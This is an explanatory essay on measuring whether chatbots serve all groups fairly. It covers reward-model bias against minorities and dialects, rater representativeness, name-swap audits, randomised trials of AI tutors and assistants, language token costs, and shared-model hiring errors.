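A matched-application audit compares decisions, such as whether to interview someone. Most of a chatbot's work, like explaining a diagnosis or drafting a letter, involves no such decision. But evaluators can examine a chatbot's objective directly.

### From comparisons to an objective

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then adjust it to give answers that people like. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, which serve as its labels. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so the language model's objective is that score.

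Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 80 per cent of raters choose A, the best-fitting reward model scores A 1.39 points above B. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the next stage. Training multiplies the original model's probability of giving each answer by exp(k × r), where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 80 per cent of the time when k is 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when k is 5, so at k = 5 people who prefer B almost never get it.

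Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say this method serves a "mythical user" because it fits a single set of scores to people with different tastes. A group can drop out of those scores because none of its members are raters or because other raters outvote those who are. The reward model may also misread the way the group's members write.

### An outvoted minority

Suppose that 80 per cent of people gain 1 unit from getting answer A instead of B, and 20 per cent lose 10 units. Raters favour A four to one, but choosing A over B has an average effect of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 units. A reward model that predicts the raters' split perfectly still scores A higher, even though it is the worse answer on average. This is another case of label bias.

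A choice records which answer a person prefers but not how much they prefer it. People choose less reliably when they care less, so the size of the majority contains some information about how strongly people feel, but the table shows that it contains little. In the third column, each person's chance of choosing A follows the formula above, with their own gain or loss in place of the difference in scores.

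| Loss to each of the 20% | Share choosing A, if people always pick what suits them | Share choosing A, if choices are noisy | Average effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 68% | +0.78 |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | +0.6 |
| 10 | 80% | 58% | −1.2 |
| 100 | 80% | 58% | −19.2 |

Once the minority reliably chooses B, a larger loss leaves no further trace in the data.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters how much they would pay to get the better answer. This would distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 100, but it would also give more influence to people with more money. The harm from being outvoted can also accumulate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a person in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of the three.

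### How far training can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the shortfall as "distortion", the best achievable average value divided by the average value people get from the trained model. They score how much each person values an answer from 0 to 1. In the example with a loss of 10, the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, and the majority values A at 0.1 and B at 0. The average value is 0.2 for B and 0.08 for A, so a model that always gives A has a distortion of 2.5.

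The worst case depends on β, a measure of how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 5 when β is 10, which matches the noisy choices in the table for a loss of 10. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small group that badly wants one particular answer, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. If the group is the right size, raters split 50:50 on every pair of answers, so no method can identify from the data which answer has the highest average value.

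RLHF cannot guarantee even that limit. With β at 10, its worst case is above 5 and at most about 25. Developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, which can make the worst case far larger. Suppose nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in 2,000 values only B. If raters almost always compare A or B with C, B wins slightly more often than A, because the few people who value B reliably choose it, while those who value A prefer C. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the original model almost never produced C, the trained model can rarely produce C either, so training pushes the model towards B. This leaves out the preferences of almost everyone, since A is worth about 200 times as much as B to the average person.

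These populations were invented to be as hard as possible, and typical shortfalls may be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues also show that an alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. It would still choose A in the 80:20 example, because A wins most comparisons. A method might do better if it could use the patterns in each rater's choices, but that requires several comparisons from each rater and data that record who made each choice.

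### Who the raters are

Early preference datasets recorded little about their raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that one of these datasets, HH, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people and does not separate one rater's choices from another's.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and values, talked to some of 21 language models about topics they chose, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Rankings of the models differed between groups. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But rankings from only 100 people vary a lot by chance, so the shifts for small groups are uncertain.

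Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when only some people choose the model. They repeatedly drew a set of American raters, picked the model those raters liked best, and calculated how well it suited everyone else. When they drew 100 white people instead of 100 representative ones, the chosen models suited non-white people worse. Those models suited the population as a whole at least as well, and an evaluator who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-white panel.

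Even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four they saw. The simulation picks among finished models, so it does not show how much the choice of raters matters when developers train a new one. The slider records intensity, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it makes people harder to compare, since one person's 90 may be another's 70. Their participants were also all English speakers, and disproportionately white, Western and educated.

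### Answers too alike to choose between

A group can be well represented among the raters and still be left out if none of the answers they rate suits the group. For example, a grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith but see only secular ones.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a separate model for each country would still leave some people's preferences out. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, all of them leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a combination that matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The main analysis excludes cases where participants chose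 an ordinary Llama answer over the specially written ones, so it may understate how many people are content with existing models' answers.

Developers usually collect preferences by drawing several answers from a model and asking raters to pick one. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, on average 15 per cent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. Training on the usual sets barely moved a model towards any of the values tested. After training on the more varied sets, models generally beat their original versions in 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. An AI judge picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these preferences from varied answers, but not that users are happier with the trained model.

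The researchers used varied answers to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so a developer can see whether raters agreed or a minority consistently preferred different answers.

### Testing reward models on dialect

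Many reward models are public, so an evaluator can test one without training a chatbot on it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from a standard test of reward models. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and checked how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher.

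All 17 models did worse on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In one of the serious errors, a reward model gave a higher score to a refusal when a user asked in Standard American English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but to an answer that gave out a PIN when the same question was in African American English.

The fall may partly reflect the translation. In an earlier check of one of the translation tools, African American English speakers rated the naturalness of its output 3.0 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also assumed that the better answer stayed better after translation, without asking speakers of the dialect to choose again.

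A further test, which compared the scores of texts with the same meaning in the two dialects, supports this caution. When software had translated the texts, all 17 models gave higher scores to Standard American English. When people had written them, six models scored Standard American English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. The human texts were mostly tweets, which look little like chatbot answers, so neither result settles the question.

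Every model also favored Standard American English answers to prompts written in African American English. This does not obviously harm anyone. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that did not.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of reasoning problems while keeping the answers the same. Eight models scored the answers differently depending on the dialect, but the differences were small, and which dialect scored higher depended on the subject. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in Standard American English, and answers to planning problems scored higher when it was in African American English.

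Such differences may have no effect on training. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer under one prompt does not change how well the reward model fits the ratings. It also does not change which answer scores best for that prompt, which is what the language model learns. The accuracy test in *Rejected Dialects* is more informative because it checks whether the dialect changes which of two answers scores higher.

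### Biases that more raters may not fix

Developers build reward models from language models, and some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based models to words about individual achievement, such as "success". The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical preference data. Recruiting more representative raters may therefore not be enough.

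The preference for standard English may have a similar origin. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models were more likely to continue African American English text in Standard American English, with no reward model involved.

Reward models that score well on general tests are not reliably less biased. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models on pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but to prefer those about gender and occupation. These tendencies partly cancelled out, so a model's overall bias score could be near zero. Across 24 models, higher scores on a general test correlated with less racial stereotyping (0.56) but not with less gender stereotyping (−0.37).

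Another approach is to compare reward scores with opinion polls. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted seven reward models' scores for the possible answers to 493 survey questions into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The overall closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best match to worst, was fairly similar across models. The best match was with people from the South with less formal education. This does not necessarily mean that the models favour those people's views, because a reward model that scores all the answers to a question about equally will match any group whose members are evenly divided.

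### From a lower score to a loss

A lower reward score is evidence that the objective undervalues a group, but it does not measure a loss to anyone. People lose only if training on that score gives them answers that serve them worse.

Demir and colleagues tested whether training changes a chatbot's answers, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or sex they mentioned. One widely used reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. The advantage was larger for answers written for those prompts, so a constant added to every score for those prompts cannot explain all of it. Standard training on such scores widened the differences in answer quality between groups.

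It also raised quality overall. Both groups may therefore have received better answers than before, with one improving more than the other.

Demir and colleagues also changed the training to reduce the gap. Their method takes the answers written for a woman and those written for a man, swaps gendered words where necessary, and scores both sets under the same prompt. If one set still scores higher, the answers differ in quality, and training pushes the two average scores closer together. They report that this reduced the differences without lowering overall quality. The method works only if the reward model judges quality well. Someone also has to decide when a difference should remain, as it should for some medical questions.

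### Training for several groups

Researchers have proposed replacing the single score since at least 2023. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives each answer a range of possible scores. In the 80:20 example, A would have a wide range, which would show the developer that people disagree about it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot represent groups whose preferences differ enough, and proposes training the language model for whichever group is worst off. With accurate rewards for each group, this method would choose B. But it would also choose B if the minority lost only a tenth of a unit, because, like Rawlsian weights, it ignores how much the majority gains.

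Later work tries to preserve the disagreement among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward models so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, for example, four of five reward models would score A higher. The method does not require information about who the raters are. The improvement tapers off after about six reward models, and someone must still decide what the chatbot should do when they disagree.

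A chatbot can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving people different answers. If the majority gets A and the minority gets B, the average effect in the example rises from −1.2 to +0.8. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93 per cent of the value the best single mix of coffees could have given it, instead of 78 per cent.

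The developer has to list the groups in advance, and the chatbot needs information about which ones a user belongs to. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because its margin of error depends on the number of raters from each group. And it covers only the people who receive the answers. If the 20 per cent who lose from answer A do not use the chatbot, they will not benefit from each user getting the answer that user prefers.

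## Measuring effects on users and bystanders of general-purpose models

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot makes people's grades, income or health better or worse, which reward scores cannot do. Choosing an outcome to measure is hard because people use the same model for different things, such as writing essays or running a shop. The trials below avoid this problem by studying one use at a time.

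### Trials that report who gained

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave some of them a business assistant built on GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The difference came from which advice the owners chose to follow, and apparently not from the questions they asked or the advice they received.

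The weaker businesses did worse with the assistant than without it, which is a harm and not just a smaller benefit. This result is consistent with an objective that omits them, since developers train chatbots to give answers that raters like, and raters don't see what happens to a struggling shop that follows the advice. But the trial does not establish that cause. Researchers could test it by giving a third group an assistant designed to suggest only steps that a weak business can safely take, and checking whether the loss disappears.

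Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose about half the classes and asked their teachers to use Google's Gemini tutor in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and an outside company set and scored the tests. The tutor raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

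Students who started stronger gained more. The fitted line gives a gain of 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student who began one below. It reaches zero at about 1.3 standard deviations below average, so the effect is mostly unequal benefit, though roughly one student in 15 may have gained nothing or lost slightly. The gain hardly varied with reading scores, although Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading holds some students back.

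An appendix to the report shows that grade 7 students who used the tutor scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than those in ordinary lessons, while grade 8 students scored 0.35 higher. Only 16 grade 7 classes took part, too few to be confident about such a small loss. The difference between the grades is harder to attribute to chance, and the overall average does not show it. The trial does not establish whether the tutor's objective, the lessons or something else explains the difference.

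The University of Maryland's provost wanted a study before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, so researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that access lowered final grades by an average of 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Across all courses, the average drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimated loss for first-generation students, whose parents did not complete university, was more than twice that for other students.

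Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor caused the lower performance in Maryland, because only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used it. If access changes nothing for people who never use a tool, the effect of using it is the effect of access divided by the share who use it. In Sierra Leone, where 69 per cent of students completed the 12 hours requested, this gives 0.26/0.69, or about 0.38 standard deviations. In Maryland it gives −0.37/0.15, or about −2.5, which is too large to be believable because it would drop an average student into the bottom 1 per cent. Either access affected students who never opened the tutor, perhaps because an official AI tool led them to think they could use other chatbots for their coursework, or the two groups of instructors differed in some other way, which could easily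 happen with 15 in each group.

The Maryland result is therefore weak evidence of omission. It is also mostly a test of direct answers, because only two instructors ended the term with the tutor in the mode that guides students towards a solution. An objective of satisfying each request can omit what the student learns, but this omission might be avoidable. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised written exams.

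### Replaying real conversations under another name

Trials include a few hundred or a few thousand people, while a developer's logs cover everything that millions of people ask. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's logs to test whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. They took the first message of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered 1.1 million English messages, 66 common tasks and six models.

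A language model then judged whether each pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Some pairs will fit by chance. If a model suggests nursing and medicine equally often regardless of the name, 25 per cent of pairs will fit the stereotype and 25 per cent will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

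The quality of answers did not differ significantly by sex or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs for a random sample of chats. The highest rate was just over 2 per cent, when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories. Rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before the reinforcement learning stage of training, so this stage, which can override minority preferences, also removed much of this bias. The results for race are less certain, because the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings for gender stereotypes but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users.

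To protect privacy, the researchers removed identifying details and had the language model read the private chats, so people worked with totals and general descriptions. The examples they published or showed to human raters came from two public collections of chats. But this means nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the results.

Like other matched tests, name-swapping does not measure loss. It also misses differences in what people ask and how they write, because both versions start from the same message. A log ends when the user stops typing, so it does not record who got the job or recovered from the illness. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

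Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about chatbots to Danish government records to study later outcomes. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which describes the same research, reports the same for intensive users and early-career jobs. These results are still averages, so some workers' gains could have cancelled out others' losses. But linked records let researchers examine any group the records identify, which chat logs seldom allow.

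### The price of an answer in different languages

A user may also get worse answers, or pay more for them, because of the language they write in. Models divide text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. Other languages often need more tokens than English to express the same thing. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

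These gaps can shrink quickly. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published a sample passage that had previously taken 145 tokens in Gujarati and 27 in English. With the new model, it took 33 and 24. At the same price per token, the Gujarati passage went from 5.4 times the cost of the English one to 1.4 times. An evaluator should repeat the count for the model people currently use.

The number of tokens is only part of the cost, because a wrong answer is worth little. A better measure is

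cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per answer / share of answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly in English and 75 per cent in Gujarati, using an average of 24 tokens per answer in English and 33 in Gujarati. At the same price per token, a correct answer costs 1.65 times as much in Gujarati. Many individuals pay a flat fee or nothing, so the extra cost probably falls first on firms that build services for Gujarati speakers. These firms may then charge more or build fewer services.

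Answer quality can also vary among people who write in English. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan and others in which GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when a description placed before them suggested that the user had weaker English or less education. To test the effect of dialect, an evaluator could ask speakers of different dialects to put factual questions in their own words, then compare the share the model answers correctly. A lower share for one dialect would be a difference in treatment, but whether it was also a loss would depend on how well those users could have answered the questions without the model.

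### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. This created a natural experiment, because Italian users suddenly lost access while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Researchers studied programmers because their work leaves a public record on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

Two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban reached very different conclusions. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data on more than 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent for two business days, then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced that paper, analysed over 36,000 users across the four working days before the ban and the four after, and found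 no overall effect on output. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been holding them back.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for novices. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and estimated that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 per cent, with the largest losses among less experienced developers. The researchers argue that a few days are too short to judge work that goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. This is a good argument for a longer study, but the extra time also allows more events in Italy to affect the results.

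Only one country had the ban, and anything else that happened in Italy at the time would have affected all the Italian users at once. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than the number of programmers in a study. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for similar changes in two periods without a ban, including the working week before Easter 2022, and found none. They also had to guess who was experienced from the age of each person's GitHub account, which would count a veteran programmer who joined in 2018 as a beginner.

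The ban was also easy to evade. Italians searched more for software that hides a user's location, and other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, still worked. If 40 per cent of developers used ChatGPT and half of those got round the ban, only 20 per cent would have lost access. A 5 per cent fall in their output would then appear as a 1 per cent fall across all developers.

Evidence from other methods does not settle the dispute. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that used a specially trained model to detect AI-written code on GitHub and found that experienced developers benefited most. It remains unclear whether novice programmers gain or lose from these tools, and none of these studies covers people who don't write code.

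### Outages and staggered access

Outages are shorter than bans but more common. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock trading, and compares each stock with itself at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Singapore Management University reports that researchers found trading volume fell during outages by roughly 10 per cent of the average. An outage of a few hours can reveal an immediate effect like this, but not a change in exam results or health. Outages may also happen when demand is unusually high, for example after major news, and the news itself could affect trading.

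Staggered access can measure slower effects if the order is random. A company could draw lots to decide which offices get a chatbot in January and which in July, then compare them for six months. If people choose when to start, the early users may already be more skilled or motivated. Comparing the years before and after a launch is weaker still, because so much else changes. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* reports a similar warning from researchers who studied the launch's effect on jobs.

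### People who never use the model

Eloundou and colleagues give the example of Lakisha, who uses ChatGPT to write a reference letter for Emily. The letter affects Emily's chances, though she is not the user. It also affects the other candidates for the job, who do not appear in the conversation.

Data about users alone can make a transfer look like a gain. If a buyer uses a chatbot to talk a seller down from $1,000 to $940, a survey of users would record the buyer's $60 saving but miss the seller's equal loss. To measure the full effect, a researcher has to record outcomes for both sides of the negotiation.

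An ordinary trial has a similar problem when people compete. For example, two similar towns might each have 100 applicants for 20 jobs. Nobody in the first town has a chatbot. In the second, researchers give one to a random half of the applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Rate | Change from first town (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| Second town, with chatbot | 50 | 13 | 26% | +6 |
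| Second town, without chatbot | 50 | 7 | 14% | −6 |

In the second town, chatbot users' hiring rate rose by 6 points, everyone else's fell by 6, and the total number hired did not change. The estimated effect from a trial in that town alone would be a 12-point increase in hiring. Researchers can detect this problem by randomising twice, as with judges and risk scores, but using towns instead of judges and including some towns where nobody gets the chatbot. They can then measure the effect on bystanders by comparing people without the chatbot in towns where others have it with people in towns where nobody does.

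The Sierra Leone trial also had bystanders, because many teachers taught both a class with the tutor and a class without it. Google and Fab AI say that any spillover between classes would have made the measured benefit too small. That is true if teachers passed on what they learned from Gemini to the class without the tutor. But if they spent more time preparing the Gemini lessons and less on their other class, the students in that class learned less and the measured benefit is too large. Comparing those students with students at schools where no class had the tutor would show which happened.

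### When every employer uses the same model

A model affects some people many times even though they never use it. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If all five rely on the same model and it makes the same errors for each, the chance is 1 in 5.

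| Cause of the errors | Wrongly rejected by any one employer | Wrongly rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer's own judgement | 20% | 0.03% |
| Half from a shared model, half from each employer's own setup | 20% | 10% |
| A shared model | 20% | 20% |

In each row, qualified applicants get one wrongful rejection on average, and an audit of any single employer would find the same error rate. The rows differ in whether the rejections are spread out or fall on the same people. An applicant can apply elsewhere after one wrongful rejection but may stay unemployed if every employer rejects them.

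*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech for this pattern. It found that some people get the wrong result from every available system. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly. The study did not cover hiring tools, so it shows that repeated failure happens but not how often job applicants experience it.

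Employers may lose too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms which all adopt one algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. Firms that share a ranking all overlook the same good applicant, whom one of them might have spotted if they had judged separately.

To measure the problem, an evaluator needs decisions about the same applicants from several employers. Multiplying the employers' rejection rates gives the share of applicants whom all of them would reject if their decisions were unrelated, which the evaluator can compare with the actual share. Employers will also agree about unqualified applicants, so a higher actual share does not by itself prove shared errors. The comparison should therefore cover only people with similar qualifications. Employers that share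 a language model may also give it different instructions, which can change its decisions a great deal, as Karvonen and Marks found. An evaluator could run one set of résumés through several employers' prompts and count the applicants who are rejected every time.

### Practical obstacles

Models often change during a study. Students in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, so the result does not describe either model alone. The Kenyan and Maryland trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students to one of several AI tutors, to a human tutor or to no tutoring. Researchers can add new models to this kind of study and compare them with older ones that students use during the same period.

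Users also decide how much to use a tool and what to use it for. Barshay describes a study of 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who had access to an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a later test than similar students who used it less, but they may have been keener on maths. Assigning access at random avoids this problem, though it measures the effect of offering the tool rather than the effect of any particular use. Recording what each person used it for would help explain the result, but could not show that one kind of use caused it.

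Developers hold most of the records. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics trials, the Sierra Leone data are neither public nor available on request. Even Google and Fab AI could not match conversations to test scores, because students shared devices. Outside researchers can instead ask the people in a trial to donate their chat histories and, with their consent, link these to exam results or earnings.

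Finally, chat logs rarely record which groups people belong to. At the time of OpenAI's study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15 per cent of a user's chats, and a name reveals little about disability or income. Researchers who run a trial can ask participants which groups they belong to before anyone gets access, so that the tool cannot affect the answers. They also need to ask the people on the other side of the transaction, such as the seller or the rival applicants, and recruit enough of them to detect a loss.
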